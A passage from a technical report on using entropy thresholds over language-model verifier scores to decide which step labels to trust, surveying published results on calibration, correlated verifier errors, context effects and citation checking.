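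In the tests by Ba and colleagues, the lower half by vote entropy had a higher error rate than the lower half by average probability on all five benchmarks. The gap was widest on HaluEval, where the error rates were 12.9% and 8.1%. Ties may explain part of this, since the six judges there could produce only four different vote entropies. Where token probabilities are available, averaging them as CoT Entropy does will break most ties.

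### Medians that move between datasets

A median threshold depends on the set of steps used to compute it. It might be 0.1 bits on easy problems and 0.6 bits on hard ones. A label with a score of 0.95, and so an entropy of 0.29 bits, would then be sent for human review in the easy set but accepted in the hard set, where the verifier is probably wrong more often.

A median threshold accepts half the labels however accurate the verifier is. If only 500 of the 1,000 labels in the worked example were right and the AUROC stayed at 0.68, the rule would still accept 500 labels, and 185 of them would be wrong. This error rate of 37% compares with under 3% when 950 labels are right. The review load is the same in both cases, so the user can't detect the difference from it.

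If the user computes a separate median for each solution, a person reviews about half the steps of every solution, even solutions where the verifier's entropy is low overall. With a single median for the whole dataset, most of the review goes to solutions with high entropy.

One alternative is to compute the median on a first batch and then keep that value. The threshold then stays put, but coverage changes as new material arrives. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) applies the same confidence cut-offs to three tasks and finds large differences:

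| Task | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.7 | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.95 | Share kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | 94.9% | 99.2% | 28.0% |
| Comparing two responses | 78.7% | 86.7% | 38.2% |
| Rating a response | 46.9% | 69.3% | 1.7% |

The task with the highest share kept at 0.95 did not have the highest accuracy. A cut-off that suits one task can be too loose for another and reject almost everything in a third.

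Coverage can also drift when the model changes. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Label Correction via Entropy Thresholding*, trained image classifiers on data with many wrong labels. They replaced the original label with the model's prediction whenever the prediction's entropy was below a threshold, which they set to the average entropy of the model's predictions after a short first stage of training.

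As training continued, entropies fell, and almost every prediction passed. In one test, a classifier that learned from its own predictions had relabelled 49,785 of 50,000 images by the 19th round, and about 76% of the new labels were right. Within six more rounds it was making confident predictions at random. A median recomputed each round would have kept accepting half the predictions, but the classifier would still have learned its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that a model cannot filter out errors that come from its own bias, so they had two networks correct each other.

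### Rare errors

When few steps are faulty, the trusted half can consist almost entirely of "correct" labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are faulty and the verifier labels 60 steps as incorrect, mostly with moderate scores. The 500 labels with the lowest entropy may include none of those 60. If so, every mistake among the trusted labels is a faulty step labelled "correct", and every "incorrect" label still needs review.

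A low error rate can be misleading here. Calling every step correct without reading any of them would be right 95% of the time, so trusted labels that are 97% right are only two percentage points better. A more useful measure is how many of the 50 faulty steps the trusted labels wrongly mark as correct.

The results of Ye and colleagues show how unequal the two verdicts can be. Their test had 1,152 steps, of which 129 were faulty. The accuracy and F1 that they report with critiques imply roughly these counts:

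| Verifier's label | Number of labels | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 847 | 42 | 5% |
| "Incorrect" | 305 | 218 | 71% |

With this verifier, a user could ignore entropy, trust every "correct" label and review every "incorrect" one. That would give 74% coverage with a 5% error rate, compared with 50% coverage and a 13% error rate for the median threshold in the worked example. It would still leave 42 of the 129 faulty steps undetected, which may be too many for some purposes. But the comparison suggests that users should check the error rate of each verdict before applying the same entropy band to both.

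### A separate median for each verdict

One way to stop the more common verdict from filling the trusted half is to give each verdict its own median. The idea comes from image analysis. Saporta, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *ESL*, trained a model to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They wanted to use its more confident predictions as training labels, and set a separate entropy threshold for each class:

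threshold for class c = max(0.1, median entropy of the pixels predicted as c)

Their entropies range from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of classes. The median threshold keeps at least half of the predictions for each class, and the minimum threshold of 0.1 keeps more than half in classes that are easy for the model. Such a minimum would also solve the problem of ties at zero, because every unanimous label has an entropy below it.

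On one pair of datasets, training on these labels raised the models' mean overlap between predicted and true regions by 1.0 to 2.2 points. This gain doesn't measure the error rate of the labels that the thresholds kept.

For step labels, using separate medians for "correct" and "incorrect" labels can raise the share of trusted labels that are wrong, because half of the "incorrect" group is then trusted even if most of its labels are wrong, as they are here. Take the 847 "correct" and 305 "incorrect" labels above, and suppose that entropy has an AUROC of 0.68 within each group. The lower-entropy half of the "correct" labels would contain about 11 wrong ones out of 424, and the lower-entropy half of the "incorrect" labels about 93 out of 152. In total, 18% of the trusted labels would be wrong, compared with around 13% for a single median.

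The assumed AUROC of 0.68 within each group may also be too high. If "incorrect" verdicts tend to have higher entropy, part of the overall AUROC comes from telling the two verdicts apart, and entropy is less useful within each group.

Separate medians make more sense when both verdicts are fairly reliable and the user needs examples of both. For instance, training a new process reward model on the trusted labels requires faulty steps as well as correct ones, and a single median might supply hardly any faulty steps.

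### Cut-offs in published work

Researchers have used fixed values, averages and percentiles other than the median as thresholds. Their results are hard to compare because they concern different kinds of entropy and often measure what happens after further training.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed thresholds to decide which model-written logical arguments need a closer check by an automated theorem prover. It skips the check if the entropy is below 7.0 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between probability distributions is below 0.065. This is the entropy of the model that wrote the argument, so it can exceed 1 bit.

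The filter accepted between 14.7% and 40.5% of the correct reasoning, depending on the model and dataset. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, it also accepted 8.5% of the wrong responses on one dataset and 6.7% on another, but in other cases it accepted almost none. (Zheng and colleagues call these accepted wrong responses false negatives, but this report calls them false positives.) Trusting the lowest fifth in the worked example gives similar figures, accepting 23% of the right labels and 8% of the wrong ones.

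*Think Just Enough* (2025) tests the mean entropy as a cut-off for accepting a model's own answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For two models all the accepted answers were right, and for a third 91% were. In the same study, the entropy of an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, was similar for right and wrong reasoning on a set of science questions, so no cut-off would have helped there. If most entropies are low and a few are high, more than half the labels usually fall below the mean and are trusted. For example, with entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.93 bits, three of the five labels fall below the mean of 0.3, and two fall below the median of 0.1.

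Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter cut in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*. They trained a small verifier on 200 labelled examples and had it judge a model's solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems. It accepted 34,731 as correct. They then kept only the 2,911 in the lowest 10% by entropy and trained the model on these.

| Training data for the mathematics model | Accuracy on new problems |
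|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled examples and all 34,731 accepted solutions | 27.4% |
| 200 labelled examples and the 2,911 with the lowest entropy | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled examples | 30.6% |

They chose 10% because the share of correct solutions rose sharply only around that point, so a median threshold would probably have captured little of the gain. The strict cut did not help in a second task, on questions about images, where they began with only about 9,000 unlabelled questions and the filter left 338 examples. Training on them gave 52.2% accuracy, the same as without training and lower than the 53.4% from all the accepted examples.

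The symmetric band doesn't apply to this filter because Kato and colleagues keep only solutions that the verifier labels correct, and they compute entropy over the model's whole vocabulary, not just the two verdicts. Using the whole vocabulary may be why entropy worked for them while the probability of the verdict token barely helped. If the verifier had put all its probability on the two verdicts, both measures would have ranked the accepted solutions identically.

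Lu and Smith instead trusted most of a language model's labels. They had the model classify texts, replaced its labels with human ones for the 5% or 25% of texts with the highest entropy, and trained a smaller classifier on the result. They conclude that the method "does not work well". The table shows the smaller classifier's accuracy with the filter and two alternatives.

| Task | Model labels only | Human labels where entropy is highest | Human labels where repeated answers differ |
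|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Political positions | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Offensive language | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Accuracy fell slightly on three of the four tasks, although the filter could only improve the training labels. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. In the worked example, reviewing the tenth of labels with the highest entropy catches only 46 of the 220 wrong ones, because most wrong labels have entropies in the same range as right ones. This may be one reason the benefit was so small. In the last column, people labelled the texts for which the model changed its answer when the examples in its prompt changed. That worked better, but it required several answers for each text.

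AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also includes an adjustable entropy threshold. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe how several models label each chatbot response safe or unsafe, and a confidential formula combines their labels. Developers can tune each model's threshold to make it more or less cautious.

Ghosh and colleagues designed the system to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, since most chatbots give safe answers and unsafe ones are rare. As a result, it labels a high proportion of safe responses unsafe. A symmetric band alone could not produce this trade-off, because a stricter threshold leaves more uncertain labels untrusted, whether they are "safe" or "unsafe". The system has to treat the two verdicts differently at some point, for example by changing an uncertain "safe" to "unsafe". Ghosh and colleagues do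 not give the threshold values, but they identify labelling mistakes as the largest source of error they have observed in the benchmark's grades.

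## How well low entropy picks out correct judgements

Low-entropy labels are correct more often than high-entropy ones, but the difference is modest. In the most direct test on reasoning steps, a randomly chosen correct label had lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two times in three. Signals that use more than the verdict's probability have done better, though mostly on other tasks. No entropy threshold can catch mistakes a verifier makes with full confidence.

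### The test on PRM800K steps

Ye and colleagues used 1,152 steps from model-written solutions to 150 of the 500 test problems in PRM800K, with one solution per problem. Their verifier was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model from 2024. They counted "neutral" steps as correct, which left 129 faulty steps (11.2%).

The comparison is between CoT Entropy, which is the entropy of the average score over ten critiques, and three other kinds of signal. Naive entropy is calculated over all the words of the critiques. For P(True), the verifier gets its own verdict alongside ten alternatives and estimates how likely that verdict is to be true. The third kind uses a separate model to turn each critique into a vector, and treats dissimilar critiques as a sign of uncertainty.

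| Signal | AUROC | Average F1 on the labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.521 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of critiques (MiniLM vectors) | 0.661 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of critiques (NV-Embed vectors) | 0.616 | 0.47 |
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.50 |

CoT Entropy scored best on both measures, but its AUROC was only 0.019 higher than the MiniLM version's, about as much as the results varied between the five runs.

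An AUROC below 0.5 means correct labels tended to look less certain than wrong ones. Reversing P(True)'s ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.671, almost as high as CoT Entropy's. But a user would need human labels to discover that the ranking was backwards, and it might not be backwards for another verifier.

The test set also has an unusually high share of flawed solutions. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake, so each solution has at most one faulty step, and 129 of the 150 solutions must end in one. A strong current model would produce far fewer flawed solutions for a verifier to check.

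### Accuracy and F1 when errors are rare

Labelling every step as correct would have been 88.9% accurate in this test, compared with 77% for the real verifier. Ye and colleagues therefore use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty steps that the verifier flags). Labelling every step as correct gives an F1 of 0, and labelling every step as faulty gives about 0.2.

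The counts worked out earlier (218 wrong flags and 42 wrong passes) leave 87 faulty steps that the verifier found, so its precision was 29% and its recall 67%:

F1 = 2 × 87 / (2 × 87 + 218 + 42) = 0.40

To test a signal, Ye and colleagues discard the least certain labels and compute F1 on the rest. The last column of the table shows the average F1 over coverage from 30% to 100%, calculated by dividing their reported area under the F1 curve by 0.7, the width of that range. Discarding labels in random order gives an average of 0.40, the same as no filtering, while using CoT Entropy raises it to 0.50.

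F1 can also mislead here, because a signal can raise it by favouring "incorrect" labels, even if that means trusting more mistakes. Trusting only the "correct" labels would let in few errors but give an F1 of 0, because none of them marks a step as faulty. Trusting only the "incorrect" labels would give an F1 of 0.44, although most of them are wrong. Favouring "incorrect" labels may be how P(True) beat random order on F1 while doing much worse than chance on AUROC.

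Ye and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve for correct labels, which is closer to what a user of the threshold needs. It is roughly the average share of correct labels among those trusted as the threshold loosens. CoT Entropy scored 0.885, and random order scored 0.786.

### Why disagreement did almost as well as the total

Ye and colleagues also ranked the labels by each part of CoT Entropy separately. Ranking by disagreement between critiques (the epistemic part) gave almost as good an F1 as ranking by the total. Ranking by the uncertainty remaining after each critique (the aleatoric part) did worse but still beat random order.

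Total entropy and its epistemic part differ most on steps where the critiques agree but each leaves the judgement uncertain. Ignoring the aleatoric part made little difference, probably because such steps were few or were no more likely than others to have wrong labels.

If the same pattern holds for other verifiers, it is a reason to run repeated critiques. The epistemic part measures disagreement between critiques, so it is always 0 when there is only one, and the one-pass method misses the part of the signal that worked better.

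### Verdict probabilities on newer models

In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested newer verifiers on fact-checking. Each verifier wrote an analysis and then a verdict in JSON. With GPT-4.1-mini, the probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases, which left almost no variation to rank verdicts by. With three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts often had higher probabilities than right ones. GPT-5.4-mini does not return token probabilities when reasoning is on.

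| Verifier | AUROC of the verdict's probability | AUROC of VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not available | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B, 9B and 27B) | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

One-pass entropy ranks labels in the same order as the verdict's probability, so it would have failed too. But it does not fail on every task. Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed tested GPT-4.1-mini on the company's own checks of generated text. The model's verdict probability had an AUROC of 0.60 for spotting exaggeration but 0.995 for grammar.

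Their alternative, VERDI, looks for signs of trouble in the written analysis. The verifier lists the claims in a text, checks each against a source document and combines the results into a verdict. VERDI then measures three things without calling the model again:

- how many of the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict
- how one-sided the results for the individual claims are
- how much of the quoted evidence really appears in the source

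A logistic regression combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words.

On three of Indeed's tasks, this method sent 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Qi and colleagues used labelled examples to fit the regression and choose the cut-offs, so results on new material may be worse. A regression fitted to Indeed's data had an AUROC of only 0.52 on news summaries.

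VERDI would also need some adapting for mathematics. One failed check is enough to make a step wrong, so a sound "incorrect" verdict may follow several checks that passed. VERDI would count those passed checks as inconsistent with the verdict and give it lower confidence.

### Uncertainty heads

In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained uncertainty heads, networks with fewer than 10 million parameters that read the internal states of the larger model writing the solution, without changing that model. For each token in a step, the head uses the scores of the most likely tokens and the model's attention to the previous one to three tokens. It averages the result over the step and estimates whether the step is faulty.

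The training data were three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K. Either a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, or the model that wrote the solutions labelled the steps. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding faulty steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B. Ranking steps at random would score about the fraction of steps that are faulty.

| Signal | MATH problems | Average of eight datasets |
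|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.173 | 0.278 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.257 | 0.324 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.465 | 0.551 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| PRM with the best average (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 0.531 | 0.565 |

Semantic entropy, the method that inspired CoT Entropy, did barely better than a random order. The heads nearly matched a PRM several hundred times their size. Combining a head with another PRM raised that PRM's result on MATH from 0.586 to 0.613, so the two seem to catch partly different mistakes.

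The advantage was smaller when Ni and colleagues used the signals to choose the best of several complete solutions. Choosing with the better head gave a correct solution 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 62.7% when using the probability of the text.

These heads measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution to detect faulty steps, not a verifier's wrong labels. They could help a user decide which steps to check, but not which of a separate verifier's labels to trust. Judging those labels would require training a head on the verifier's own states, with examples of its right and wrong labels. The test's reference labels are also imperfect. They came from DeepSeek-R1, whose labels matched people's on 95% of steps from PRM800K and 87% from ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs.

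### Vote entropy, predictive entropy and SCUR

For panels of judges, Ba and colleagues compared vote entropy and the entropy of the average probability, often called predictive entropy, with a method of their own. Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR) needs no human labels:

1. Fit a statistical model to the judges' probabilities, and use it to predict each judge's probability from those of the others.
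2. Take the entropy of the average prediction, and measure how badly each judge's own probability fits its prediction.
3. Where possible, measure how much the probabilities change when the two candidate answers swap places or the grading instructions change.
4. Convert each of the three signals to a percentile z between 0 and 1, by comparison with a reference set of items.
5. Combine them: risk = 1 − [(1 − z1)(1 − z2)(1 − z3)]^(1/3).

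One very high percentile is enough for SCUR to assign a high risk. In an example from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred the wrong answer, so the vote entropy was 0. But the judges' preference was extremely sensitive to changes such as swapping the answers, and SCUR assigned a risk of 0.967.

The panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average across five benchmarks. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the half of the verdicts that each measure ranked safest.

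| Measure | Average AUROC | Wrong verdicts in the safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.629 | 19.7% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.673 | 17.4% |
| SCUR | 0.702 | 14.7% |

Much of SCUR's advantage may come from asking the same question in different ways. On HaluEval and MMLU, where Ba and colleagues had no reworded or reordered versions, SCUR beat predictive entropy by less than 0.01 AUROC. On the three benchmarks with such versions, the margin was 0.02 to 0.08, although the largest gain comes from a test set of only 40 items.

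SCUR also had the highest average AUROC on every benchmark when Ba and colleagues kept only items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, where vote entropy is least useful. The evidence comes from panels judging whole answers, but one could test a step verifier similarly by rewording its instructions and checking whether its labels change.

### Scores stuck near 0 or 1

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found the same near-total certainty as Xu did when they asked language models whether an AI agent's stored notes followed from its earlier conversations. With Gemma-4-31B, 84% to 99% of the scores were at the lowest measurable value. The software returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and the less likely verdict was usually not among them.

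Liu and Zhao recovered the exact probabilities for 120 of these judgements to check whether the software had caused the near-certainty. The losing verdict had a median probability of one in ten billion and a maximum of about four in a billion. Using the exact values changed none of the 120 decisions, so the near-certainty came from the model. The median probability gives an entropy of about 0.0000000035 bits, far below any threshold a user is likely to set.

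Despite this confidence, Gemma accepted between 59% and 77% of the 78 notes that the conversations did not support, depending on the set-up. Because so few of its scores were moderate, entropy was probably close to zero for most of these mistakes.

The verifier's verdicts were also unstable. When Liu and Zhao asked it to check four additional statements, all true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

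In their tests, another verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, often wrongly accepted notes that linked plausible facts in a way the conversations never established. Depending on the checking method, it accepted 65% to 88% of such notes, but at most about 10% when irrelevant text replaced the plausible facts. In mathematics, a step that draws an unjustified conclusion from two true statements could mislead a verifier in the same way.

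Liu and Zhao's remedy is to record the log-odds of each verdict, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the score. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a score of 0.9999999999 to 1, so very confident labels become ties, but their log-odds stay distinct. A losing probability of one in ten billion gives log-odds of about 23, and four in a billion gives about 19.

Liu and Zhao used log-odds throughout their tests. For Qwen, they could set a threshold this way, but the model still accepted 77% to 85% of the unsupported notes. For Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were so close to all-or-nothing that the researchers gave up on a tuned threshold and took whichever verdict was more likely. Log-odds prevent ties in the ranking but can't make it a better guide to which judgements are correct.

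### Blind spots that repeated checks share

Repeating a check helps less than it seems to if every check misses the same mistakes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, quantifies this for a system that accepts an answer only if it passes all k checks. Each mistake has its own probability α of getting past a check, because some mistakes are harder to see. The probability that a random mistake passes all k checks is the average of α^k.

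Suppose the average α is 0.3, so one check catches 70% of mistakes. If every mistake had that same α, ten checks would let through about six in a million. If α varies enough to give two checks of the same mistake a correlation of 0.3, Han's formula gives very different results:

| Number of checks | Mistakes that pass all of them, if independent | Mistakes that pass all of them, with a correlation of 0.3 |
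|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first few checks catch the mistakes that are easy to see. Most of the remaining mistakes are ones the verifier tends to miss, so later checks catch fewer and fewer. The same arithmetic applies to ten critiques of one step. With these figures, 1.8% of faulty steps would get ten "correct" votes, and so a vote entropy of 0. That is about 3,000 times as many as if the votes were independent.

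Some mistakes may get past the verifier every time. If half of the answers are right to begin with and a tenth of the wrong ones always pass, at most 91% of the accepted answers can be right, however many checks are run.

Extra checks can make results worse because they also reject correct answers. In one of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty.

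Han suggests measuring the problem by collecting mistakes that the solution writer really made and having the verifier judge each one at least twice. Two verdicts per mistake are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the mistakes that the verifier always misses takes many more. If the verifier misses a mistake 97% of the time, it will miss it in all of ten verdicts 74% of the time, so ten verdicts hardly distinguish that mistake from one it always misses.

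If the correlation is high, Han advises against adding more checks of the same kind and recommends finding one that fails differently, such as a model from another family or a tool. He tested his estimates only on simulated data, where they recovered the correlations he had built in, and he did not test the remedy on real verifiers. Changing the model family may not be enough. He cites a study in which nine leading judges from seven families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

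### Checking against outside records

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models on a different kind of check, the checking of citations. They built a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries and asked the models to tell the real ones from the fabricated or altered ones. They also measured how far each model's confidence was from its accuracy.

| Verifier | Fabricated entries missed | Real entries wrongly flagged | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
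|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 5% | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 15% | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 16% | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 70% | 0.316 |

A small gap does not guarantee that a threshold will work. A verifier that reported a confidence of 0.9 for every entry and was right 90% of the time would have no gap, but its confidence could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also sort confidences into ten equally wide bins before comparing them with accuracy, so the measure can't show whether labels with a confidence of 0.99 are more reliable than those with 0.91.

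To reduce wrong flags, they use a cascade. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, first looks up each entry in bibliographic databases and labels it verified, fabricated or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a language model. This resembles an entropy threshold, except that the uncertainty comes from missing or conflicting records rather than a model's probabilities, and a language model reviews the uncertain entries instead of a person.

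In the main test of 1,119 entries, the program reached a decision on 86%. The published rates imply that it failed to flag about 109 of the 606 fabricated entries, and that all but about four of those were among the ones it marked uncertain. By comparison, the median threshold in the earlier worked example sent only 70% of the wrong labels to review. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade missed 1% of the fabricated entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. (Entries that neither stage could resolve counted as fabricated.)

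Kim and colleagues tested their remedy under favourable conditions, because they had developed the program alongside the benchmark's list of error types. They describe the result as an upper bound and leave tests with other first-stage programs to future work.

Outside records can also make a verifier worse. When using the same program was optional, Sonnet wrongly flagged 43% of the real entries, more than three times its rate without tools in tests from the same period. Kim and colleagues explain that models with lookup tools tend to flag an entry as soon as one search finds no match, although every database lacks some real papers. They recommend flagging an entry only if several databases lack it, and a recalculation with three databases supported this.

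### Earlier work that makes a verifier lenient

A verifier's earlier work in the same conversation can change its labels. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had models judge whole solutions from ProcessBench. In some runs, the conversation already contained a finished exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then been asked to repair it. The new task was the same in every run.

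The earlier exchange reduced wrong flags in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions. The reductions ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The next table uses one wording and compares the exchange with having no earlier conversation.

| Verifier | Wrong flags: without → with earlier repair | Wrong passes: without → with earlier repair |
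|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

Wrong passes rose slightly while wrong flags fell, which suggests that the models became more reluctant to report an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no clear improvement in how well the models told sound solutions from flawed ones, though their test could have missed a small improvement.

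The change helped in this case. Of 50 wrong flags from Ministral that were checked, 41 were plain mistakes by the model. But the change would only worsen a verifier that already passed too many faulty steps. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models made far fewer wrong flags, and the earlier exchange still cut them by a similar proportion.

The effect may not apply to every model. The researchers had chosen these three because their answers responded to changes in framing. One of the two models they excluded, Gemma-4-31B, made slightly more wrong flags after the exchange.

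A shift like this can also move labels across an entropy threshold. Suppose a faulty step has a score of 0.85, and so an entropy of 0.61 bits. This is above a threshold of 0.47 bits, so a person reviews it. If the earlier exchange adds 1 to the log-odds, the score becomes 0.94 and the entropy 0.33 bits, and the rule accepts the wrong label. Sampling more critiques in the same conversation would not reveal the problem, because the earlier exchange would influence all of them.

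Mazaheri and Mazaheri advise caution about asking a verifier to judge work in a conversation where it has already made a repair, but they do not test a remedy. Starting a new conversation for each judgement would remove the earlier exchange, but would require sending the problem and the solution so far again each time.

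## Whether verifier scores match how often they are right

A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often the steps are correct, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. A verifier can rank its labels well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, its low-entropy labels may be more reliable than the rest even though one in ten of the steps it scores at 0.99 is faulty. AUROC can't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the labels. Calibration matters most to users who set a fixed entropy threshold, since a score of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits whether or not nine in ten such steps are correct.

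### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups steps with similar scores, usually into ten bins of equal width. It then compares each bin's average score with the share of its steps that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of steps in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one:

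Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower values are better for both. Suppose three verifiers score the same ten steps, eight of which are correct, and all three label every step "correct".

| Verifier | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for every step | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 for five correct steps; 0.6 for the other five, of which three are correct | 0 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
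| C | 0.99 for the eight correct steps; 0.7 for the two faulty ones | 0.148 | 0.098 | 1 |

For verifier C, the top bin holds eight steps, all correct, with an average score of 0.99, so the gap is 0.01. The other bin holds two steps scored 0.7, neither correct, so the gap is 0.7. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.148.

Verifier A gives every step the same score, 0.8, which is the average success rate. All its steps fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share correct, so its ECE is 0. But every label also has the same entropy, 0.72 bits, so any entropy threshold would accept all ten labels or none. Verifier C has the worst ECE, yet a threshold of 0.5 bits would accept its eight right labels and send the two wrong ones to a person. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that a model can get a low ECE by giving the same score every time,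 as Verifier A does.

The Brier score separates A from B because it also reflects how far the scores spread towards 0 and 1 (their sharpness). But it has no natural target, since B is perfectly calibrated on these steps and still scores 0.12.

Users of an entropy rule should also check whether an ECE was computed from the verifier's scores or from its confidence in its labels. Suppose a verifier scores 100 steps at 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are correct. The ECE is 0.1 for the scores but 0 for the confidence, which is always 0.9 and matches the 180 of 200 labels that are right. All 200 labels have the same entropy, but a fifth of the "correct" labels are wrong and none of the "incorrect" ones are. This imbalance shows up only in the ECE of the scores.

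### PRMs overestimate the chance of success

Park and colleagues tested how well process reward models (PRMs) predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. They had six language models write solutions to mathematics problems and continue each solution several times from every step. They then compared the PRM's score at each step with the share of continuations from that step that reached the right answer.

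The next table gives the ECE of the main PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after the proposed correction. MATH500 contains 500 problems similar to those used to fit the correction. The 60 AIME problems are harder and less familiar.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500: before → after | AIME 2024 and 2025: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
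| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The uncorrected error was larger on AIME for five of the six models. Nearly all of it came from scores that were too high, which accounted for 0.402 of the Brier score of 0.414 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. One reason is that the PRM has no information about which model will finish the solution, so it gives the same score whether a strong or a weak one does.

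The standard remedy for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest method for neural networks and often the most effective. Park and colleagues found it inadequate for verifier scores. Its single adjustment can help when every score is too high, as with Llama-3.2-1B, but it can't lower the scores on hard problems without also lowering those on easy ones. Two other standard methods had the same limitation.

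Their own method, quantile regression, retrains a small part of the PRM, so the correction can depend on the problem and the position of the step. The PRM then predicts three values for the success rate instead of one: a low estimate (the 10% quantile), a median and a high estimate (the 90% quantile). For a quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate s, the training penalty is

β × max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − s)

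With β = 0.1 and an observed rate of 0.4, predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while predicting 0.2 gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The PRM therefore learns a low estimate, which the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

The most impressive figure in the table, 0.004, should be treated with some caution because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so a PRM that always gave a score near 0 would do about as well. When Park and colleagues gave every non-empty bin equal weight, the error after correction was 0.131. By that measure, the correction also slightly increased the PRM's error for two of the six models on MATH500.

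The study also shows that calibration and ranking depend little on each other. Park and colleagues describe another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, as already fairly well calibrated. But when it selected the best of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, accuracy was 62.8%, lower than the 75.6% from a single attempt. The poorly calibrated Qwen PRM raised accuracy to 86.4%.

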